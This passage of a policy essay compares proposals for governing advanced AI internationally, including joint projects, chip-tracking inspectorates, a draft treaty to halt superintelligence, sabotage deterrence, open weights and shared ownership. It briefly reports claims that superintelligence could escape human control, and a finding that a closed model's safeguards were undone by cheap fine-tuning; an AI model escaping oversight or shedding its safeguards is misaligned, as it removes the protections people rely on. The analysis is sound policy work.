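Chatham House, a London policy institute, points out that big scientific projects often run late and over budget. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked over a decade to design and build CERN's largest particle accelerator. A data centre should be easier because its owner can add chips in batches, but the numbers are still daunting. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki estimated in 2024 that Europe would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to compete by 2026. The European plan sets aside about €25 billion for data centres, less than the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt site.

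Abecassis and colleagues reply that bridge powers need not match American spending. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came fairly close to the leaders for less money, and they would bet on new methods that the leading companies neglect. Even a project that stayed behind could train researchers, lower costs for local firms and give its members bargaining power. This is a fair defence of the investment, but such a project would do nothing to prevent a capability monopoly. Belfield's partnership would handle cost better, because it would draw on American technology companies as well as allied governments' funds.

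The proposers also worry about slow decisions. Brundage concedes that his project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy, and he wants its founders to agree in advance how they would wind it down. Petropoulos and colleagues would confine member governments to large strategic questions and let research directors hire staff and buy equipment without asking permission. Forethought would give the other members a say in only a few decisions and leave daily business to the United States. That should keep the project fast, but largely by excluding the other members from most decisions.

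Hiring may be harder than raising money. A public laboratory must compete with the pay at leading companies, and Chatham House adds that safety researchers who move there could lose access to the systems they most need to study. Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful, because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers either work outside the United States and China or come from other countries. But that count includes people who already have good jobs in California, so it doesn't show how many would join. Reddel and Pataki suggest recruiting a few famous scientists to attract the rest, as the British and American safety institutes did with Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano.

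Security makes recruitment even harder. Belfield says protection against foreign spies could involve windowless rooms, no personal phones, limits on travel, and questions about money, drugs and sex. More member states also mean more places from which secrets can leak. He replies that the United States already shares sensitive intelligence and weapons technology with close allies, and that American agencies would guard the project's computers.

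An overly secretive project can frighten rivals into racing and hide its mistakes from people who might correct them. Brundage would therefore keep the weights secret but be open about most of the project's other work, with strong protection for whistleblowers. Belfield thinks a joint project would have trouble hiding a large training run because too many governments would have to know about it. That could reassure China, though his plan would also keep the newest chips from China.

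### Whether the idea distracts from binding rules

Politicians find building a laboratory more appealing than forbidding something. Chatham House warns that a CERN for AI devoted to technical fixes could draw attention away from regulation, accountability and public debate. Some advocates of binding international limits argue that merging the leading companies while everyone else paused might reduce the danger, but that governments are far more likely to found a new laboratory that trails behind and slows nobody down. If the world lacks enforcement more than research, states should first agree on what no developer may do, and then create an agency to check compliance.

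The objection applies most strongly to the European plans, at least when their supporters present them as a way to calm the race. The plans are easier to defend as insurance against dependency. Abecassis and colleagues also argue that states with capable models of their own would have more influence over international rules. Belfield wants governments to pursue his partnership alongside domestic regulation, an international inspection agency and an agreement to control advanced chips.

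MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI both include binding rules and would depend on them. Brundage concedes that his plan might fail, as did the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Before MAGIC could have a monopoly, its members would need to find and stop forbidden training runs on one another's territory. States that could do that might not need to jointly own a developer.

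## Many developers under international inspection: designs and the case for them

Under inspected plural development, AI companies keep their present owners and an international body inspects all of them. Supporters want outsiders to have two protections against monopoly: rivals strong enough to match the leading company, and inspectors who can see what it is doing.

### Why cheating would not pay

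Companies and governments race partly because they can't see one another's work. Suppose two developers would both prefer to slow down, but each fears that the other would carry on in secret, so neither does. Inspection would let both slow down, provided that inspectors would catch a secret project before it produced a lead that nobody could close.

Much therefore depends on breakout time, meaning how long a cheat would need to build such a lead. If inspectors need six months to find the project and governments need another six to shut it down, they can stop a cheat who needs two years but not one who needs six months, even if everyone else complies.

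Inspection also leaves ownership of frontier models spread among many developers. Anyone who took over an exclusive joint project would control the only frontier models. An inspectorate owns no models, so a government that bribed or bullied the inspectors would still face rival developers. But inspectors who can halt training anywhere in the world also have considerable power, and the designs differ widely in who directs them.

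### What an international body could do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives an early list of eight tasks that international bodies could take on. Four concern the technology itself: safety research, scientific consensus on risks, building frontier models, and spreading access to them. The rest concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips.

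Ho and colleagues then ask which tasks would serve which aims. They think standards help with safe development but do nothing about rivalry between states. They judge that only monitoring and control of inputs would clearly help with that rivalry. A government that expects AI to make it more powerful has little reason to obey a standard that nobody enforces.

They thought monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult, although rival powers might share an interest in safety. They also left open the question of why a country would join.

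### An agency that audits regulators

Belfield proposes access to advanced chips as the reward for joining. His scheme starts with national rules. A company planning a very large training run (above 10²⁶ FLOP in the rules he built on) would notify its government, and in later years would also submit a risk assessment and wait for approval. It would also protect its weights from theft, report how it used its biggest data centres, and let independent testers examine the model before release. A company that refused would not get enough chips for a frontier run.

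An International AI Agency would harmonise these national systems and check that governments enforced them. Belfield expects it to grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, which would test models together, then agree on safeguards, and only later try out audits of data centres. Like the nuclear agency, it would also be responsible for spreading the technology's benefits.

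A separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would put pressure on countries by letting them import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. Members would first give every such chip an identity number and enter it in a registry, then record each transfer and carry out random audits. Belfield thinks the threat to withhold chips is credible because so few firms make them. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each type of equipment that nuclear exporters control.

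In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar approach called jurisdictional certification. Their international body would also certify countries and leave national regulators to police companies. Members would refuse to import goods from an uncertified country if they were made using AI, and could also deny that country chips. Losing export markets would hurt even a country that made all its own chips.

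The threat to withhold chips could discipline nearly every country except the two most likely to produce a monopolist. American companies design most AI chips, so the United States would have to cut off its own developers, and China is building its own supply chain. The agency would also let a developer that passed every test extend its lead without limit. Outsiders could inspect the leader but would get no help in catching up.

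### An agreement to halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, wants to stop the leader as well. Its researchers believe that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably escape human control and kill everyone if it were built with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty of fifteen articles that would halt development, possibly for decades. The treaty's limits on training depend on the amount of computation used.

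| Training | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve; only listed methods | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine | More than two years |
| Further training of existing models, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | More than ten weeks |

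Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s into a declared facility where inspectors worked continuously. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Owners would keep their chips and could go on running existing models. If inspectors couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its operator would have to switch it off. The parties would track new chips from the factory onwards and normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the agreement.

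Limits on chips would not work for long on their own. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years. Nobody would be monitoring a run of that size, and sixteen H100s could finish it in three days.

The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose training much more effective, let people train large models across scattered sites, or produce better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would continue. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because they estimate that the leading AI companies together employ only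 about 5,000 technical staff. They admit that a few people working on a wholly different approach to AI would be hard to find.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which acts by consensus and initially has no other members. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council tracks chips, reviews training runs and keeps the list of permitted methods. Its director-general can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Either government can veto the Technical Body's decisions.

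The veto extends to inspections. Any party can request a challenge inspection, and once the Council calls for one, the suspected country has 24 hours to open the site. But both Council members must agree to the call, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues would make up for this with other sources of evidence. Both governments would keep using their intelligence agencies and receive everything the Technical Body learned, and all parties would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

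A country under suspicion would have five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, demand that the country give up its chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence could sabotage, seize or bomb the suspect facility, even in a country that had never signed. The attacker would have to publish its aims and stop once the danger had passed, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but only after giving up its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment.

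Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for all this does not exist, and they suggest starting with hotlines and confidential yearly disclosures. In 2025 they judged that existing models were too weak to bring superintelligence much closer, so it was safe to leave them running. AI systems now do part of the research at leading companies, so the draft's reasoning implies that inspectors would have to control how people use finished models as well as what they train, a much harder job.

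### Plan A: slowing down together

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, calls for delaying superintelligence instead of halting its development indefinitely. The group, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the thinking behind the plan is that people can't prevent superintelligence forever but can slow it down until the world is ready. In the plan, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

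The plan is written as a story. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the text, explains that the American government makes only good choices in the story, while other governments pursue their own interests. The story helps show whether the parts of the plan fit together, but it is not evidence that governments would behave this way.

hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, sets out the opening steps. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, and all new training stops. After long negotiations it resumes under joint rules. The United States and China control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other side can audit.

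The planners estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and calculate that a government that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. These estimates are the plan's answer to the problem of breakout time, and the rest of the deal depends on them.

Existing companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, would do the training. In the early 2030s they would work under a ceiling on capability, which both countries would raise by the same amount at the same time. In the mid-2030s they would stop at roughly the level of the most gifted humans and use those models to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons for not waiting much longer, including that arms control agreements tend not to last. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in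 2026.

More companies would reach the frontier because of what the planners call total research transparency. Developers would publish their algorithms and training code, so followers could copy the leader's methods instead of rediscovering them. The leader couldn't pull away while others caught up, because nobody may go above the ceiling. Most of the training data would stay in a restricted database that AI systems could audit.

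Developers would not publish the weights, and the deal would ban new advanced open-weight models. The planners argue that removing the refusals from a finished model takes far less compute than training a new model from published code.

The countries that join would form a Consortium, which would decide what companies may train and release. Members outside the United States and China would host data centres, use the models and receive a share of the wealth. It is unclear how much say they would have. The planners write about more countries having power over AI, but Astral Codex Ten calls these members "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

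The last element is mutually assured compute destruction. Each of the two main powers could destroy the other's AI chips, but would lose its own if it did. To make this possible, American data centres would be built in places such as Mongolia, and Chinese ones in Canada.

### What would happen to a company in the lead

Suppose an American company is nine months ahead of its nearest rival and two years ahead of a developer in a mid-sized country. Under Belfield's agency, the company could keep or extend its lead as long as it met the safety rules. The developer in the mid-sized country could buy advanced chips once its government had earned a certificate. This would help the developer follow but not necessarily catch up.

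The 2025 draft would stop the American company from building anything stronger, but it would also stop everyone else from catching up. Rivals could train new general-purpose models only up to 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the same limit as MAGIC's and well below the scale of GPT-4. The American company could keep selling access to its best existing model, perhaps for decades, with no new competitor to push down the price. Open-weight models would reduce this advantage, since people could keep running the copies they already had. But a country that needed the best model would have to buy access from the company that was ahead when the halt began.

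A halt therefore preserves the leaders' position unless the agreement makes them share access. Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure as an inducement to join, but none of the fifteen articles obliges a company to sell its best model or limits what it may charge. Ho and colleagues had already suggested a public-private partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and a halt would make such a body much more important.

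Plan A deals with the lead most directly. The nearest rival would read the leader's methods and catch up beneath the ceiling, probably quite soon. The mid-sized country's developer could read them too, but it would still need enough chips, and the US and Chinese governments would control who got the chips.

Under the draft or Plan A, neither government could easily gain a monopoly on its own, but the two could still do so together. A reader who commented on the plan argued that any arrangement for spreading power closely resembles one in which those who run it keep the power for themselves, and that they would have every reason to choose the second. One of the planners replied that a group of governments, some of them democratic, is much less dangerous than a single dictator. That is a fair comparison with the worst outcome, but it would not help a third country defend itself if the two main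 powers made a deal at its expense.

### Disputes over what to allow

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Plan A is incomplete as an agreement. The plan explains at length how governments would monitor and destroy each other's compute, but has almost nothing on how they would settle disagreements about what to permit. In one example from the plan, a training practice becomes forbidden if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", generally agree that it is unsafe. Trade treaties exist partly to give states a better way to settle disputes than by relative power.

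The essay's author doubts that either power would sign. Each would be giving the other a way to cripple its economy, which the other might use in a dispute unrelated to AI. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's did, China could gain by triggering the destruction of both sides' chips.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but no instrument shows that an AI system is about to get out of control, so leaders would rely on experts who disagree. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that exposed data centres could tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm. Nuclear-armed submarines reduce that temptation because they would survive an attack.

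One of the planners answered that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. In this view, even a loose deal is better than the present situation. That may be true once a deal is in force, but it doesn't explain why two wary governments would agree to one. A fuller procedure might not be enough either. The 2025 draft has deadlines and technical reviews, but nobody can overrule Washington or Beijing when they disagree.

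### Surveillance

Plan A would tap the cables of AI data centres to check how companies use their chips. The LessWrong essay warns that governments could read whatever passed through the taps, which by then might include the AI advice people use to run their businesses and political campaigns. The plan sets aside a little computing for services that keep no record of conversations. Its worldwide limits are 100,000 H100-equivalents for services that never keep records, 100 million for those that sometimes do, and 100 billion for those that make no promise about records. If companies used all three allowances, about 0.1% of the computing would offer any such privacy.

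The ban on open weights would stop people who wanted more privacy from running a new advanced model on their own machines. The essay also points out that elaborate threats would hold each government to the limits on training, but nothing similar would hold either of them to the privacy rules. Séb Krier, a critic who works for an AI company, objects more generally that the inspections are designed to catch governments breaking the deal, not abusing their powers.

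*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) argues that the American government can already look into data centres, and that the taps would let foreign governments and the public see what Washington can see now. This overlooks a difference that a reader of the LessWrong essay pointed out. Officials who want someone's conversations today have to get them from the company that holds them, while the taps would give them direct access.

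Under questioning, a planner made the larger concession that the deal would still work reasonably well with much more private use and no ban on open weights. The planners think that allowing open weights would probably enable terrorists to engineer pandemics eventually, though better defences might by then prevent the worst outcomes. Some of the surveillance is therefore meant to prevent misuse, and governments could drop it without giving up the limits on training.

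### Efficient new algorithms

Other critics think Plan A is too open. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one argued that researchers who share ideas freely will probably discover how to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make counting the chips in large data centres useless. This critic would allow only vetted researchers to see advanced work and would make it a serious crime to pass it on.

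The planners share part of the worry, because nobody can erase knowledge of an algorithm once it has spread. They want most progress to come from more compute, which inspectors can count. They also expect transparency to slow invention, since a company that must publish a new method can't profit much from finding it. They would consider restricting what researchers may tell one another if there were political will, but fear this would leave the public less able to judge the risks.

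Secrecy also makes the deal itself harder to verify. Another commenter pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret and neither could be sure that the other had not. Publishing the algorithm would avoid that problem by giving it to everyone, including small groups that no inspector could find. A sympathetic reader would rather restrict the world's supply of chips heavily, which would also slow the search for new algorithms because researchers need chips to test them. The reader thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years.

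## The case against international control: allied lead, open models and private ownership

Joint projects and inspectorates both give new power to an international body, which might abuse that power or use it too slowly. Critics have proposed instead that democracies stay ahead in AI, that rivals sabotage any bid for dominance, that developers spread the technology widely, or that people everywhere buy shares in it. Most of these critics object to a world body that owns AI or licenses its development. With the main exception of the US government, they object much less to inspection, and several call for it.

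### Staying ahead and bargaining from strength

The case for an allied lead starts from how much power AI might bring. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined a country with 100 million AI geniuses in its data centres. It could assign 10 million to military strategy, 10 million to weapons research, and so on. Amodei thinks an army three years behind in AI could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

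Amodei wants democracies to develop powerful AI first, because he fears that autocracies could use it to make repression permanent. The democracies would form a coalition, share chips and chip-making equipment with one another, and deny both to adversaries. Members would also coordinate safety rules, help defend one another and renounce AI-powered repression at home, while keeping full authority over their own affairs. The coalition would admit less friendly countries once they met its standards, and Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join. Its bargaining strength would come from the gap between life inside and outside the coalition, which members would deliberately widen.

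The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also values a lead for the time it provides. Its 2026 report on the automation of AI research makes 23 recommendations. Seven would extend the American lead, for example by tightening controls on chip-making equipment, protecting weights from theft, and stopping rivals from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Brundage argues similarly for a joint project, on the grounds that a developer far ahead can slow down without being overtaken. But six other recommendations would speed up the development of verification technology, and another would have Washington prepare verification measures with China, so the institute treats the lead as preparation for a possible agreement.

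Supporters of international control answer that an allied lead is itself a monopoly, held by a friendlier group. Amodei's coalition has conditions of membership but no inspector or court to enforce them. If an American government used AI to spy on its allies, they could hardly expel the country that designs most of their chips. Amodei does write that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and he wants courts or review panels to be able to switch off autonomous weapons. But these would be national safeguards, which foreigners could not enforce.

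Supporters of an allied lead reply that every agreement needs somebody strong enough to enforce it. Belfield's inspection agency also relies on a threat to withhold chips. This is a good argument for having some lead, but it doesn't settle how large the lead should be. The United States couldn't force China to accept terms or pause for long if it were only three months ahead. With a three-year lead, by Amodei's comparison, it would hardly need China's agreement, and China would have good reason to attack before the gap grew that wide. Amodei doesn't say when the coalition should stop extending its lead and start to bargain. Anthropic also gains from chip controls that hold back its Chinese competitors, although that doesn't make his argument wrong.

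### Washington's objection to global governance

The US government rejects international control on principle. "We totally reject global governance of AI," said Michael Kratsios (2026), who directs the White House science office, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He argued that bodies that centralise power in the name of safety make it more likely that somebody will use AI for tyranny, and that rules aimed at speculative risks entrench established companies and shut developing countries out. He also said governance should be local because people in different countries have different needs.

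Most advocates of inspection use nuclear power as a model, but Kratsios argues that fear of it left a source of abundance unused for decades. He offers other countries American data centres and open models that they could own and run within their borders while their own companies develop alternatives.

US opposition to global AI governance has hardened since early 2025. The United States refused then to sign a non-binding declaration at the Paris AI summit, but officials had not explicitly rejected global governance, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. They did so later that year in a statement to the UN Security Council. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, urged countries to seek "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies, as IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. The administration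 also saw possible benefits in working with partners on some issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

On 21 September, twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global body to oversee AI. The United States abstained, and the proposed body resembled one Anthropic had proposed, according to Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*. The next day, President Trump rejected "globalist" control and promised to keep racing for undisputed leadership (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*).

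Since then the United States has accepted more oversight, but only domestically or with partners. In November it joined eight partners in an effort to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*. On 4 December the White House announced that American developers would set minimum oversight standards by the end of January 2027 and hire an external auditor to verify the safety of their models, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). External audits could make American companies easier to check, but the agreement as reported gives other governments no role in checking them.

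A foreign government might answer Kratsios by quoting his own administration. He said that the United States did not want to impose global standards, but the government's web page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards". On that view, other countries will live under common rules whether or not they help to write them.

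They also remain exposed to decisions in Washington. In June 2026, two of the most capable American models became unavailable worldwide for 18 days because of the US government, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). A country running open models on its own machines would have kept its service, as Kratsios could reply, but its models would have been some months behind the best.

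China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), so Washington cannot simply argue that its main rival would refuse. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's stance.

### Deterrence by sabotage

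Perhaps no state could win a race for dominance, because its rivals would wreck the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The mechanism works as follows:

1. A government's spies report that a rival is close to superintelligence, probably because its AI systems have begun to do AI research on their own.
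2. The government fears both possible results. If the rival keeps control of the system, it could dominate everyone else. If it loses control, everyone is in danger.
3. The government sabotages the project. Insiders or hackers quietly corrupt the training, and if that fails, open cyberattacks hit the cooling or power supply. Missiles are the last resort.
4. The rival foresees all this and doesn't make the attempt.

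Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this already describes relations between the AI powers, so nobody has to negotiate a treaty first. They reject a voluntary halt because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid, and no side could verify that the others had stopped. They also reject a national project to build superintelligence in the desert, because satellites would easily spot it and China would not wait for it to succeed.

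Deterrence of this kind depends on several assumptions. Governments must be able to see how far a rival has got. Data centres must stay exposed, which Hendrycks and colleagues think likely because building them underground could take three to five times as long. A government whose project is attacked must accept the loss rather than start a war. There must also be enough time to act, yet they suggest that automated research might compress a decade of progress into a year. At that speed, if a government took three months to confirm a report and agree on an attack, its rival would make two and a half years' worth of progress in the meantime.

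Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer several critics. David Abecassis argues that the dangerous phase might last only days or weeks. They reply that in most projections it lasts months or years. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, point out that a state that abandons its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still make a determined state spend money on protection and choose less dangerous methods. The RAND group also fears that poor intelligence could lead a government to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race for superintelligence carries this risk, whether or not anyone calls it deterrence.

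That last reply works against people who would let the race run, but not against supporters of inspection, who want to let officials look inside a data centre before anyone decides to attack it. The two sides are close on this point. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, and suggest a joint off-switch. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of deterrence need no new treaty but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. The theory therefore partly explains why hostile governments might one day admit inspectors.

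Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes deterrence by sabotage as a forecast about how frightened governments would behave. That forecast could be wrong, and even if it is right, deterrence protects mainly the states that can carry out the sabotage. A small country would depend on one of them sharing its fears. No government is likely to attack a data centre to stop a commercial monopoly that grows slowly through sales.

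### Open weights

Supporters of open models would prevent monopoly by giving everyone a copy that no supplier controls. The best recent case for this approach comes from outside the leading AI countries, in *The Open-Weight Paradox* by Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District. He cites research finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer the chips used for AI. Most governments can't train a frontier model, but they can download a smaller one, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to their own language and laws.

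Gomes argues that restricting open weights would move the danger somewhere harder to see, as people turned to smuggled chips, foreign suppliers or tools their employers had banned. One smuggling network moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Restriction would also not address the same danger in closed models. Researchers undermined the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, using only ten training examples at a cost of less than 20 cents.

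Critics of open models object that nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. Hendrycks and colleagues think that publishing weights that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely to use them. The researchers want an international agreement against releasing models with the skills of an expert virologist.

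Gomes defends open models but accepts that the same weights that give a country independence also let people remove the safeguards. He therefore proposes controlling the chips under international inspection. The chips would keep a signed record of large training runs and send regular reports to an authority. A multilateral body, loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set the standards, audit disputed cases and refer serious violations to member states. Several parties would have to agree before anyone could switch chips off.

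One of his rules also seems to work against openness. It would use chips to tie the most capable models to registered installations so that nobody could make unauthorised copies. A government could still hold such a model under licence but could not freely copy and share it, and that freedom is the main attraction of open weights.

Open weights work against a monopoly on capability, but much less well against a monopoly of power that rests on compute. If OpenAI published its best model, a country with 10,000 H100-equivalents could run it too. OpenAI has about 1.74 million, so it could run 174 times as many copies. The difference hardly matters for translating government forms, but it would matter a great deal if the copies were designing the next model or searching for flaws in other countries' software.

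### Defensive technology and competition law

If attack is easier than defence, people look for a strong protector, who may become a tyrant. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, therefore proposes making defence easier, an approach he called defensive acceleration in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. Societies would speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as secure software, air filters, vaccines and better ways to check information, without giving anyone the power to rule. Small independent groups could then live safely alongside larger ones. He cites Switzerland, with its mountains, as an example of how good defences help self-government.

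Unlike publishing everything, this approach favours some technologies over others. It could also help under any of the designs for international control, because better defences give inspectors more time. However, some attacks may remain easier than defending against them. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have a strong advantage in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. New vaccines and air filters, for example, have to reach whole populations to stop an engineered virus that needs to get through only once.

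Buterin accepts that defence might not be ready in time. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he considered a temporary brake as a fallback. Large AI chips would work only while several international bodies kept signing a regular authorisation, which they could withhold only from all chips at once, not from a chosen country or company. A central body would have much more limited power under this scheme than an inspectorate that judges each training run, but the scheme would still require one.

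Existing competition law is the other tool for dispersing control of AI. Authorities can block mergers, forbid exclusive contracts and order a dominant company to deal with its rivals. Applied early, these powers could stop a leading AI company from buying its challengers or tying up the supply of chips. They also leave decisions with independent courts and don't require governments to trust a new world agency.

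Antitrust law is slow, however, and in the US it does not forbid a monopoly that a company wins by making a better product. The US government sued Google over its dominance in search in October 2020, and the judge ordered remedies only in September 2025. In AI, Google caught up with its rivals within weeks in late 2026, and a competitor could fall out of contention just as quickly. A government may also prefer not to weaken a national champion while it is racing another country. Supporters of antitrust enforcement can reply that competition authorities need only keep several developers in business, which is easier than managing the frontier. That would help against a corporate monopolist, but not if the state itself directed the companies, since it would then control the authorities as well.

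### Shares for everyone

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a model that would leave private developers in place and let people and governments everywhere buy shares in them. In his example, a publicly traded American company would follow US safety rules, and foreign governments could own shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The US government would promise not to nationalise the company or impose special taxes on it. It would have more to lose by breaking that promise if the company had data centres in several countries.

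Bostrom relies on property because courts, investors and governments already know how to protect it. Rich and influential people in many countries would lose money if Washington seized the company, so they would resist. Rival states could gain peacefully from the company's success, which might make them slightly less eager to race or to sabotage it. A treaty organisation, by contrast, could take years or decades to become effective.

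He also thinks the arrangement would be fairer than a national project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Worldwide share ownership has a coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while a project in which Americans had equal stakes and nobody else had any would have one of about 0.96. But this assumes that ownership of AI companies would be spread as it is for other companies. Founders and early investors now hold much of the stock, so the true figure for private ownership could be higher.

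The model has two versions, one with several companies and one with a single company. In the single-company version, governments might hinder competitors, and the US government might agree not to enforce competition law while the favoured company bought them up. Bostrom does not choose between the two versions. Wide ownership is therefore compatible with a capability monopoly, and whether it protects outsiders depends on the rights their shares give them.

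### What a small country's stake would buy

Suppose a country of five million people has a national pension fund that invests $10 billion in such a company. The company is worth $2 trillion, so the fund owns 0.5%. In a very good year, the company earns $250 billion and pays out everything left after American corporate tax at 21%. The fund receives about $990 million, or nearly $200 per citizen. The US Treasury, which owns no shares, collects $52.5 billion, about 53 times as much.

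The country's votes depend on the class of its shares. In Bostrom's illustration, Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B ten and Class C a thousand. If 98.9% of the shares are Class A, 1% Class B and 0.1% Class C, the fund's 0.5% of the shares, all Class A, gives it 0.24% of the votes, while Class C holders have 48%. Bostrom suggests that countries which sign a framework for responsible AI might be allowed to buy Class B shares. If the fund held half of the Class B shares instead, it would have 2.4% of the votes.

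| Event | What the stake gives | What it does not give |
|---|---|---|
| The company becomes enormously profitable | Dividends and a rising share price | A share of American tax revenue |
| The directors approve a dangerous training run | A small vote at the next election of directors | A right to inspect the run or stop it |
| The company neglects its public purpose | A right to sue, if it is a public benefit corporation | Much chance of winning, since courts usually defer to directors |
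| Washington restricts access to the best model | Continued dividends, if the company still makes a profit | Access to the model |
| Washington seizes the company | Other angry investors as allies, and perhaps a claim for compensation | Power to prevent it, unless the country hosts data centres |

The American government could also limit the stake. A federal committee reviews foreign investments and can block a purchase or restrict the investor's votes and access to information. Data centres offer more protection than shares do. Bostrom suggests that each country in a group could hold a cryptographic key, and the machines would run only while enough of the countries kept sending approval. A small country with a key would have some power, shared with the others. But this would require an agreement between governments, and it would resemble the shutdown switches in Forethought's plan for a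 joint project.

A company cannot easily give outsiders a say through its shares while also protecting its mission from its shareholders. Since Anthropic's flotation, foreign investors have been able to buy its Class A shares, much as Bostrom recommends, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders together control the board. This arrangement stops profit-seeking investors from overruling the trust, and it also leaves foreign governments with almost no influence as shareholders.

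Supporters of international control can therefore argue that the model would compensate a small country for a monopoly but not protect it from one. Bostrom concedes much of this, accepting that the US government might restrict exports of the best systems, that rivals such as China might keep their own projects, and that some states might find a joint project more legitimate. In a preamble to a later version, he calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he does not hold it with great conviction. He argues that critics should compare it with what governments might actually do, such as nationalising the leading company, rather than with an ideal world body.

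The defence of private ownership is convincing against nationalisation, because a foreign shareholder with a tiny vote still has more say than a foreigner with no vote. It is weaker against inspection, which needs no change of ownership. Bostrom says his model could work alongside international bodies that set standards, monitor developers and enforce rules. The small country could keep its shares and still ask for inspectors. Doubling its Class A holding, by contrast, would cost another $10 billion and leave it with less than half of one per cent of the votes.

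## How non-profit control has held up at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's charity and Anthropic's trust both have the formal power to overrule investors. We can only tell whether they can use it in practice when serving the public purpose would cost investors a lot of money, and that has rarely happened in public. OpenAI has the longer record, which includes the only time either body publicly defied its company's investors.

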